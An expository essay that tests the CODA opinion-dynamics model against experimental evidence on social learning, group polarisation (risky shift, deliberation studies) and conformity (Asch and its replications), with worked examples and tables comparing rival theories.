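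The last row of the table shows an error in the opposite direction. A rational player who knows that everyone else is rational should copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees and more, because his guess is better than hers. Most villagers and about half the students did not. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) shows that copying is the best policy less often than the original theory claimed, but the correction affects only one position in the three networks that the participants played on and leaves the reported results unchanged. The row is still weaker evidence of underweighting than it looks, because a player who suspects that her well-connected neighbour is a DeGroot learner has good reason not to copy him.

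Richardson and colleagues cite work by Mannes showing that people rely on their own judgement more than is optimal under the models. They also note how easily people dismiss the views of millions of political opponents. Liberman et al. (2011) review proposed explanations for why people favour their own judgement, including that they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind someone else's, and that they overestimate their own ability. Soll and Mannes tested both ideas and found that neither adequately explained the effect. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust too little, but the influence of people's earlier judgements seems to last longer than anchoring effects usually do.

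This is evidence against CODA as a description of single updates. Its agents take a neighbour to be right 70% of the time and move by the full 0.847, but people appear to move by less. A person who gives each choice only a fraction w of the weight it deserves moves by wν, the same step as a CODA agent with a lower α. The table shows the results when the neighbours are in fact right 70% of the time.

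| Weight given to each choice (w) | Step | α that would give this step | Agreeing looks from 55% to 99% | Doubt after 800 agreeing looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 6 | 4 × 10⁻²⁹⁵ |
| 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 11 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |
| 1/3 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 16 | 7 × 10⁻⁹⁹ |
| 1/10 | 0.085 | 0.52 | 52 | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it, and undoing it takes no fewer contrary observations. Smaller steps also make a person's own evidence count for more. At w = 1/3, someone with one private tip needs to see more than three opposing neighbours before she goes along with them.

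Suppose the five friends, three with tips for school A and two with tips for B, each give the others' announcements a third of their proper weight. After the first exchange the two friends with B tips still prefer B, though the five tips together favour A, so at this stage they have learned too little. They change to A after the second exchange. From then on, everyone hears four announcements for A in each exchange and moves four thirds of a step further towards A. By the sixth exchange all five are more than 99% sure of A, though the tips still justify only 70%. With full weight they would have passed 99% three exchanges earlier, at the third.

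The outcome would be different if the step shrank with repetition. Let the first look at a neighbour have weight w, and let each further look at the same unchanged choice have a fraction r of the weight of the look before. The neighbour's total weight, however long he is watched, approaches

w(1 + r + r² + …) = w/(1 − r)

One independent judgement should get a total weight of 1, so the observer overcounts only if w + r is greater than 1. This happens in basic CODA, where w = 1 and r = 1, and in Martins's memory version, where w = 1 and r is a little over a half if μ starts at one half. Someone with w = 1/3 and r = 1/2 gives her neighbour's judgement a total weight of two thirds, so she never becomes as sure as she should be.

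The experiments leave r uncertain. In Weaver and colleagues' first experiment, Jim's two repeats together had 49% of the effect of two new people, which fits an r of about 0.6. With that r, a person overcounts a neighbour who repeats endlessly only if they gave the first look more than 40% of its proper weight. But the ratings were of popularity, and Jim spoke only three times. In a smaller experiment from the same paper, 60 students advised a company on whether to recruit its chief executive from outside. Three comments by one employee swayed them exactly as much as three comments by three employees, which implies an r of 1. The villagers, who kept responding to echoes, also seem to have given repeats considerable weight.

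A CODA agent's belief depends on the margin of votes, so 12 votes to 2 and 110 votes to 100 both put it ten steps from undecided. Martins's mixers, who look for the right share of each option, would estimate 81% from the first tally and 52% from the second. Most people respond more like the mixers when they judge an unseen statement from the votes of a randomly chosen jury. Their confidence follows the share of votes in favour, and a large jury that divides almost evenly leaves them nearly undecided.

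A person who judges by shares still becomes more confident as unanimous votes accumulate, but slowly. She is 92% confident after ten votes and 99% after a hundred, whereas a CODA agent with α = 0.7 is more than 99.97% confident after ten. But each juror votes only once, so we can't tell from these judgements how the same people would respond if the jury announced its verdict again the next day.

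## How much of group polarisation and conformity does the model explain?

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He asked people to advise imaginary characters who faced a gamble. In one dilemma, an engineer with a secure job can join a new firm that pays better but may fail, and participants name the lowest chance of success at which he should take the new job. After discussion, groups accepted lower odds of success than their members had accepted alone, and psychologists began to write about a "risky shift".

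The name "risky shift" was too narrow, because groups can also shift towards caution. Glaeser and Sunstein report in their survey of the experiments that Taiwanese groups became more cautious on many of the questions that made American groups more daring. American groups also became more cautious about some decisions, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. The best predictor of the direction of the shift was the median member's position before the discussion.

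In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes and called it group polarisation. Their French participants, in groups of four, rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them and rated them again. The table gives results from this and other early experiments. Most of them come from Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude's *Group-Induced Extremization*, which reviews the first ten published studies.

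| Experiment | Scale | Average before | Average after | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni 1969, de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni 1969, Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8% |
| Myers and Bishop 1970, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Myers and Bishop 1970, more prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | −1.7 | −3.0 | 7% |
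| Fraser, Gouge and Billig 1971, dilemmas that invite risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 13% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig 1971, dilemmas that invite caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3% |

David Myers and George Bishop grouped American high school students with others who held similar racial attitudes. Discussion widened the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups from about 4.6 points to 6.4. Students who answered twice without a discussion didn't shift. Most other experiments required each group to agree on one answer, which might have exaggerated the effect, but where researchers asked members again individually, the shift was still there.

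Later experiments used live political questions. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Their later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), adds that opinions shifted even when people gave them anonymously, and that group members' views became more alike.

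Not every like-minded group polarises. In a 1975 experiment by Myers and Helmut Lamm, groups with feminist views moved 0.95 points on a scale from −3 to +3, while groups with traditional views of women didn't move significantly. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä had Finns discuss immigration with a facilitator, rules and balanced background material. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant, even when they talked only with other opponents. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Americans factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, then showed them estimates from members of their own party. The estimates became more accurate and the parties moved closer together.

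Becker and his co-authors' result is weaker evidence against CODA than it looks, because their participants saw numbers and were trying to estimate a number, and Martins's agents also stay moderate when they exchange exact estimates of a mixture. The Finnish result is harder for CODA to explain, since the groups did what usually polarises people. The balanced material may have outweighed the members' agreement, but if so, the basic model leaves out something that can reverse its prediction.

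### Where the model gets the direction right

A CODA agent needs only its neighbours' choices to update its beliefs, so people should polarise after learning what others think, even without hearing why. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) cites two experiments from the 1970s in which people became more extreme after only seeing how others had answered. In one of them, by Myers, seeing other people's advice made participants more daring on dilemmas that invite risk and more cautious on those that invite caution. Such exposure usually has a smaller effect than a lively discussion.

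People seem to respond to the reasons others give as well as to their choices. *Extreme Justifications Fuel Polarization*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, describes an online experiment in which participants could split money equally or discriminate against a supporter of the opposing party. The experimenters varied what participants learned about other people's choices and justifications. Extreme justifications led to more discrimination, particularly when many others were already discriminating. A CODA agent responds only to choices, so it can't respond to the justifications that accompany them.

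The model also implies that agreement should raise confidence and disagreement should lower it. Robert Baron and his colleagues tested something close to this in the four studies of *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996). College women's ratings of how attractive people were became more extreme when others agreed and less extreme when others disagreed. Dental patients gave more extreme ratings of a dental chair's comfort after another patient or the dentist had agreed with them. In a third study, people whose views others had confirmed were more confident and gave more to charity.

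The fourth study varied how long the women had for their first look. Agreement and disagreement changed their confidence more when the first look had been short. Bayes' rule predicts this, because other people's opinions should change someone's confidence more when she has little evidence of her own. The attractiveness ratings, however, changed about as much after a long look as after a short one. Baron and his colleagues' statistical analysis suggested that agreement made ratings more extreme by raising confidence, but if confidence were the only cause, the ratings should also have changed more after a short look.

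Talking with people who disagree should moderate opinions, and it usually does. The clearest case is an experiment by Mäs and Flache. *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* (Turner and Smaldino, 2020) describes it in detail. Participants had to choose between two towns as the site for a leisure centre. Each received two arguments for one town and one for the other, and passed them on one at a time by computer, first to three people who leaned the same way and then to four who leaned the other way. Average opinions became more extreme during the first three rounds and moved back towards neutral during the last four.

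CODA agents would produce much the same curve. If each started half a step from undecided, three agreeing partners would move it to three and a half steps, and four opposing partners would then move it to half a step on the opposite side. But participants exchanged arguments, so this experiment can't show whether they were responding to their partners' positions at all.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups split evenly on a question. The two sides moved a long way towards each other, much further than like-minded groups moved apart. In a CODA group of six, split three to three, each member sees two allies and three opponents, so at first both sides drift towards the middle. US appeals court judges also fit the pattern. Glaeser and Sunstein report that, in more than twenty areas of law, Republican appointees vote in an especially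 conservative way when all the judges on a panel are Republican appointees, and Democratic appointees vote in an especially liberal way when all are Democratic appointees.

According to Turner and Smaldino, two experiments on risk found larger shifts in groups that started further from neutral, though nobody has established this for political opinions. In a CODA group that is nearly neutral on average, some members lean the other way, which slows the drift. Groups with a more extreme average have fewer dissenters and drift faster. Once everyone is on the same side, greater starting confidence no longer speeds up the drift, and the visible shift shrinks as people approach 100% confidence. The model therefore predicts that shifts grow with initial extremity up to a point and then shrink.

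Mock juries depart from the pattern. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens. The juries' punitive damages awards were systematically higher than the median juror had favoured before deliberating. The researchers explain this by a rhetorical asymmetry, in which it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. In CODA the two directions are interchangeable unless the modeller gives the steps different sizes, and the model gives no basis for deciding which step should be larger.

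### How far opinions move, and what is moving

The model predicts far too large a shift. If ratings from −3 to +3 are read as probabilities from 0 to 100%, the average member in the de Gaulle experiment began 65% sure of a favourable view and ended 70% sure. A CODA agent with α = 0.7 in her place would have reached 96%, or 2.76 on the scale, after hearing once from each of three companions who all leaned her way. With one dissenter among the three, it would have reached 81%. If all three agreed with her and she heard each of them once, the actual shift corresponds to an α of about 0.52, and to a lower α if she heard them more often.

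The comparison is rough because CODA describes confidence that one of two options is better, while most polarisation experiments measure how extreme a position is. A person can be certain that a president is fairly good, or think there is a 60% chance he is the best the country has ever had. Confidence and extremity may nearly coincide when people are asked whether they agree with a statement such as "nuclear power plants should close". They differ when a jury decides how much to award, since the group could become much more certain of a middling figure.

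Glaeser and Sunstein note that greater confidence usually accompanies greater extremity, and Baron's path analysis also suggests a link. But few of these experiments measured how probable people thought it was that they were right, so most can't show whether beliefs approach certainty, as the model predicts. Ratings have a ceiling, so somebody who went from 99% to 99.9999% sure would tick the same box before and after.

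A group's average can also become more extreme without any member doing so. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. After they talk, only the dissenter moves, from −2 to 0. The group's average rises from 1.5 to 2, so the group has polarised by the usual measure, but no member holds a more extreme view than before, and the average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues argue that much of the early evidence arose in this way, though at least one study had found that individuals also became more extreme.

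In a CODA group, the dissenter would drift towards the majority, and the three others, who see more agreement than disagreement, would become surer of their view. The second effect is the distinctive one, so experiments in which everybody starts on the same side are more informative than experiments with mixed groups.

Answer scales also distort the measured shifts. Turner and Smaldino point out that people whose opinions vary continuously must round them to fit a seven-point scale, so someone who moves from 1.45 to 1.55 reports a jump from 1 to 2. In their simulations, rounding sometimes exaggerated the shift, sometimes understated it and sometimes reversed its direction. This casts doubt on the exact size of the shifts reported in the early experiments, which mostly used such scales, but rounding is unlikely to have produced outward shifts in so many of them.

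### Rival explanations

Psychologists have mostly explained group polarisation in two ways. According to persuasive arguments theory, each person knows only some of the arguments on an issue. Members of a group that leans one way mostly voice arguments for that side, and some of these are new to the others, who then lean further. This is close to the rational pooling of evidence. According to social comparison theory, people want others to see them as at least as far in the admired direction as the average person. In the risk dilemmas, a typical person would accept a 4 in 10 chance of success but guesses that others would insist on 5 or 6 in 10. When she learns that others are just as bold, she becomes willing to accept a lower chance.

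Brauer and colleagues add a third influence, repeating one's own attitude, which can work even without a listener. In an earlier experiment by two of them and a colleague, people who stated their attitude to an issue more often became more extreme about it. They suggest that each statement draws a person's attention to the features that fit her view and away from those that don't. Basic CODA has no counterpart to this, but Martins and Galam's version has one, since its agents count their own vote.

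Turner and Smaldino's model produces polarisation with even fewer assumptions, because its agents neither want to be more extreme nor infer anything from one another's choices. They move towards one another, as in averaging models, but the more extreme an agent's opinion is, the less it moves. On a scale from −1 to +1, an agent at o makes only the fraction 1 − |o| of the change it would otherwise make. Suppose two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 would each move 0.12 towards the other at the first exchange. The moderate agent makes 80% of that move and reaches 0.296, while the more extreme agent makes 20% of it and reaches 0.776. The group has polarised, since its average has risen from 0.5 to 0.536, and if the agents continue they meet at about 0.61.

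The theories make different predictions about cases that an experimenter could set up.

| Situation | CODA | Persuasive arguments | Social comparison | Stating one's own view | Stubborn extremists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with identical views learn only that they agree | more extreme | no change | more extreme if the agreement surprises them | no change | no change |
| People hear new arguments but not who holds which view | no change | more extreme | no change | no change | no change |
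| One person repeats the same statement | a full step each time | change the first time only | change the first time only | only the speaker changes | a further pull towards the speaker |
| A group splits evenly | sides draw together at first | sides draw together | sides move apart | sides move apart | sides draw together unless very far apart |
| Someone ends up beyond the group's most extreme starting view | possible | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

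The evidence for comparing these explanations is incomplete. People polarise after hearing new arguments without knowing the others' views, which CODA can't explain. They also polarise after learning the others' views without hearing their arguments. Persuasive arguments theory has trouble explaining this, though its defenders can answer that people who learn that others favour a risk start thinking of reasons for it. Social comparison theory does poorly with evenly split groups, because it implies that the gap between the two sides should widen.

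Supporters of the two older theories argued about this through the 1970s. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone adequately explain the shift, against critics who thought that comparison supplies the motive and arguments make the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis concluded that both processes operate. Nobody in this debate had CODA's mechanism in mind. An experiment showing that people shift after learning only others' positions doesn't separate CODA from social comparison, because both predict that people become more extreme when they learn that others agree. The two theories differ in whether people take the agreement as evidence or as a standard to live up to.

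Brauer and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing CODA's repeated looks. They formed 35 groups of four Colorado students who agreed on five political issues and disagreed on a sixth, included so that the students wouldn't notice their agreement on the others. Each student had 15 one-minute, one-on-one meetings, in which each person had 30 seconds to state a view on an assigned issue. A fixed schedule determined how often each student spoke about each issue (zero to six times) and heard about it (zero to five times).

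The students' final ratings were on a 29-point scale, so a rating could be at most 14 points from neutral. After adjustment for initial ratings, the final ratings averaged 5.81 points from neutral on issues the group had discussed and 4.84 on other issues. Brauer and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of contact contributed.

| Kind of contact | Added distance from neutral | Probability of so large an effect by chance |
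|---|---|---|
| Each time the student stated a view | 0.09 | under 2% |
| Each time the student heard a view | 0.05 | not significant |
| Each different person the student heard | 0.21 | 5.1% |

In basic CODA, a person's fifth statement counts as much as their first, so only the number of statements heard should matter, not the number of speakers. The estimates suggest the opposite, but they are imprecise. The effect of each statement heard could plausibly lie between −0.04 and 0.14, and that of each new person between zero and 0.42. The results therefore favour an agent that keeps one entry per neighbour, but they don't rule out some double counting.

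These numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the shift CODA's mechanism could explain. The average student stated a view on each issue 2.6 times and heard it from 1.4 people. Speaking would then explain about 0.23 of the 0.97-point gap between discussed and undiscussed issues, and hearing other people about 0.29, or 30%. The rest may come from thinking about the issue for longer. The 30% includes any effect of new arguments and social comparison as well as any inference from others' agreement, so it is the most CODA could explain in this experiment.

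One further finding does resemble double counting. Stating a view repeatedly had more effect in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. Across 16 groups, the correlation between this reuse and the effect of repetition was 0.62, and it stayed above 0.5 when Brauer and colleagues allowed for the quality of the arguments. In a second study, they told some groups to reuse each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so, and speaking had more effect in the groups that reused them. A student who hears her own argument repeated by someone else learns nothing new about the issue, yet it seems to strengthen her view. Martins's agents make the same mistake when they count the agreement of neighbours they have persuaded as new evidence.

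A newer class of explanations does not assume that people infer anything from an opinion's popularity. In *Opinion Homogenization and Polarization*, Konovalova and Le Mens describe three models in which connected people come to agree and separate groups drift apart only because of what each person happens to encounter. In the first, Florian is a student newly arrived in Barcelona whose friends mostly favour Catalan independence. If a few poor arguments put him off independence, his friends will keep exposing him to better ones, but if poor arguments put him off the other side, he will rarely hear its case again and may never discover his mistake. In the second model, he remembers the strongest argument he has heard, which probably comes from the side whose arguments he hears more often. In the third, he states opinions himself and comes to favour those that meet with approval.

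In a 2006 study, Matthew Salganik and colleagues let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs online and download any they liked. When listeners could see earlier download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. A CODA agent would take the counts as evidence of quality, but listeners may have just tried the popular songs first. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to make everyone listen to the same songs and vary only the counts.

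### Conforming to be right and conforming to be accepted

Lamm and colleagues give two reasons why a minority moves towards a majority: it hears more arguments for the majority's side, and it feels that the majority expects it to move. Agents in CODA can only have a reason of the first kind, because they use a neighbour's choice only as evidence about which option is better, and the model doesn't include a desire for approval.

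Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show how strong the second kind can be. A student sat in a row of people who said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The students went along with it in about 37% of those rounds, though about a quarter of the students never did. People judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time.

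Glaeser and Sunstein cite Asch as evidence that people attend to others' opinions even when those are patently wrong. In CODA with α = 0.7, a student who is 99% sure of what she saw would change her mind after six wrong answers, but not after five, so the model can reproduce this kind of conformity. It can also reproduce one of Asch's best-known variations, in which conformity fell by about three quarters when a single ally gave the right answer. An agent who heard six wrong answers and one right one would still be 59% sure of what she saw.

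Other variations fit the model less well. Three people giving the wrong answer produced nearly as much conformity as larger groups did, whereas each additional CODA neighbour adds a full step, and three would have left the student 89% sure. People might reasonably have suspected the later speakers of copying the earlier ones, but CODA agents never do. A more serious problem for the model is that conformity fell by about two thirds when the student wrote her answers privately instead of saying them aloud. If she had come to believe the group, writing her answers would have made no difference, so most of the conformity was public agreement without private belief.

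Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated the two motives in 1955 and called them informational and normative influence. Their participants answered anonymously by pressing buttons in booths, which reduced conformity but didn't abolish it. Offering a prize to the most accurate group, which gave members a reason not to let the others down, roughly doubled conformity. Participants also conformed more when they judged the lines from memory. An informational account predicts this last result, since a person who is less sure of her own evidence needs fewer opposing votes to change her mind.

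Replications have given varying results. Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer reported in 1980 that British science and engineering students conformed once in 396 trials. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of 133 studies from 17 countries found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in more collectivist countries. The social consequences of standing out plausibly vary in this way, but it is hard to see why the value of other people's eyesight as evidence would.

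Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader's 2023 replication in Switzerland found a conformity rate of 33%, close to Asch's. Paying participants for correct answers reduced it to 25%. People who believed the group was right would have had no reason to change their answers for money, so this drop, about a quarter of the conformity, was social. The rest could have been social or come from believing the group. An overview from the reference publisher EBSCO suggests that people may have conformed about lines because they had no commitment to the subject. Franzen and Mader's participants also conformed in 38% of cases when the questions were political, which counts against that suggestion.

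The two kinds of influence can reinforce each other, as in Glaeser and Sunstein's model of groups with a norm. If 70% of a person's neighbours privately favour A, and a third of the rest say they do in order to fit in, she sees 80% choosing A. Her drift towards A rises by half, from 0.4ν to 0.6ν per look. CODA describes her response to her neighbours' choices reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why some of them conformed.

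### Believing what the local group believes

Martins ends his first CODA paper by suggesting that the model can help explain why social pressure leads people "to believe blindly in whatever opinion is shared by its local group", despite different opinions in the wider society. The model does produce unfounded local beliefs, but social pressure doesn't cause them, because nothing in the model penalises dissent. If the model is right, people can end up with these beliefs while sincerely trying to find the better option.

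The phrase about different voices is also a doubtful description of the model. An agent inside a domain never meets outside opinion, so it has none to disregard, and an agent that does meet a dissenter gives the dissent full weight. Real people usually know that others disagree, and they have reasons for not listening.

Sunstein (2009) emphasises a group's separation from others. He argues that members of a separated group can discredit outsiders' information and views, so that nothing interrupts their polarisation as they keep talking. He applies this to terrorist networks and to everyday matters such as what to eat and where to live. Basic CODA has no equivalent, but Martins's later models of distrust and of learned trust do, since their agents discount dissent or even treat it as support.

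The model also leaves out group identity. Cohen's *Party Over Policy* reports four studies in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on their own party's position. That position outweighed both the content of the policy and the person's ideology, even when people thought carefully. CODA could reproduce this result by having people assign a high α to members of their own party and a low one to opponents, but this would assume that people think their own side is much more reliable without explaining why.

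Two details of Cohen's studies do favour an account based on belief. The party's position changed what people assumed about the policy's factual qualities and its moral meaning, so they seem to have done more than repeat that position. They also denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it influenced others. Jessica Keating and colleagues found something similar when like-minded people discussed whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush had been the better president. Participants underestimated how far the discussion had moved them, because they misremembered their earlier views. People can't discount an influence they don't notice, which may be why they treat repeated opinions as fresh evidence.

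Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to know how much local agreement comes from influence. CODA agents have fixed neighbours or move at random, whereas people choose their friends, partly for their opinions. American students who don't join fraternities or sororities tend to be more liberal than those who do, and the gap grows during college. Mutual influence would produce that pattern, but so would students steadily moving into groups that suit them. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to groups, but the groups typically talk for minutes, while the extreme beliefs in Martins's simulation took hundreds of looks at neighbours' choices to develop.

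Finally, agents in basic CODA never find out whether they were right, whereas the experimenters in Martins's model of scientists could. The mother who chose school A will see her child's teachers and exam results within a year, and will soon learn more from these than she did from the neighbours. The citizens of Boulder and Colorado Springs had no comparable test of their views on affirmative action, so they had much less evidence that could outweigh their neighbours' agreement.
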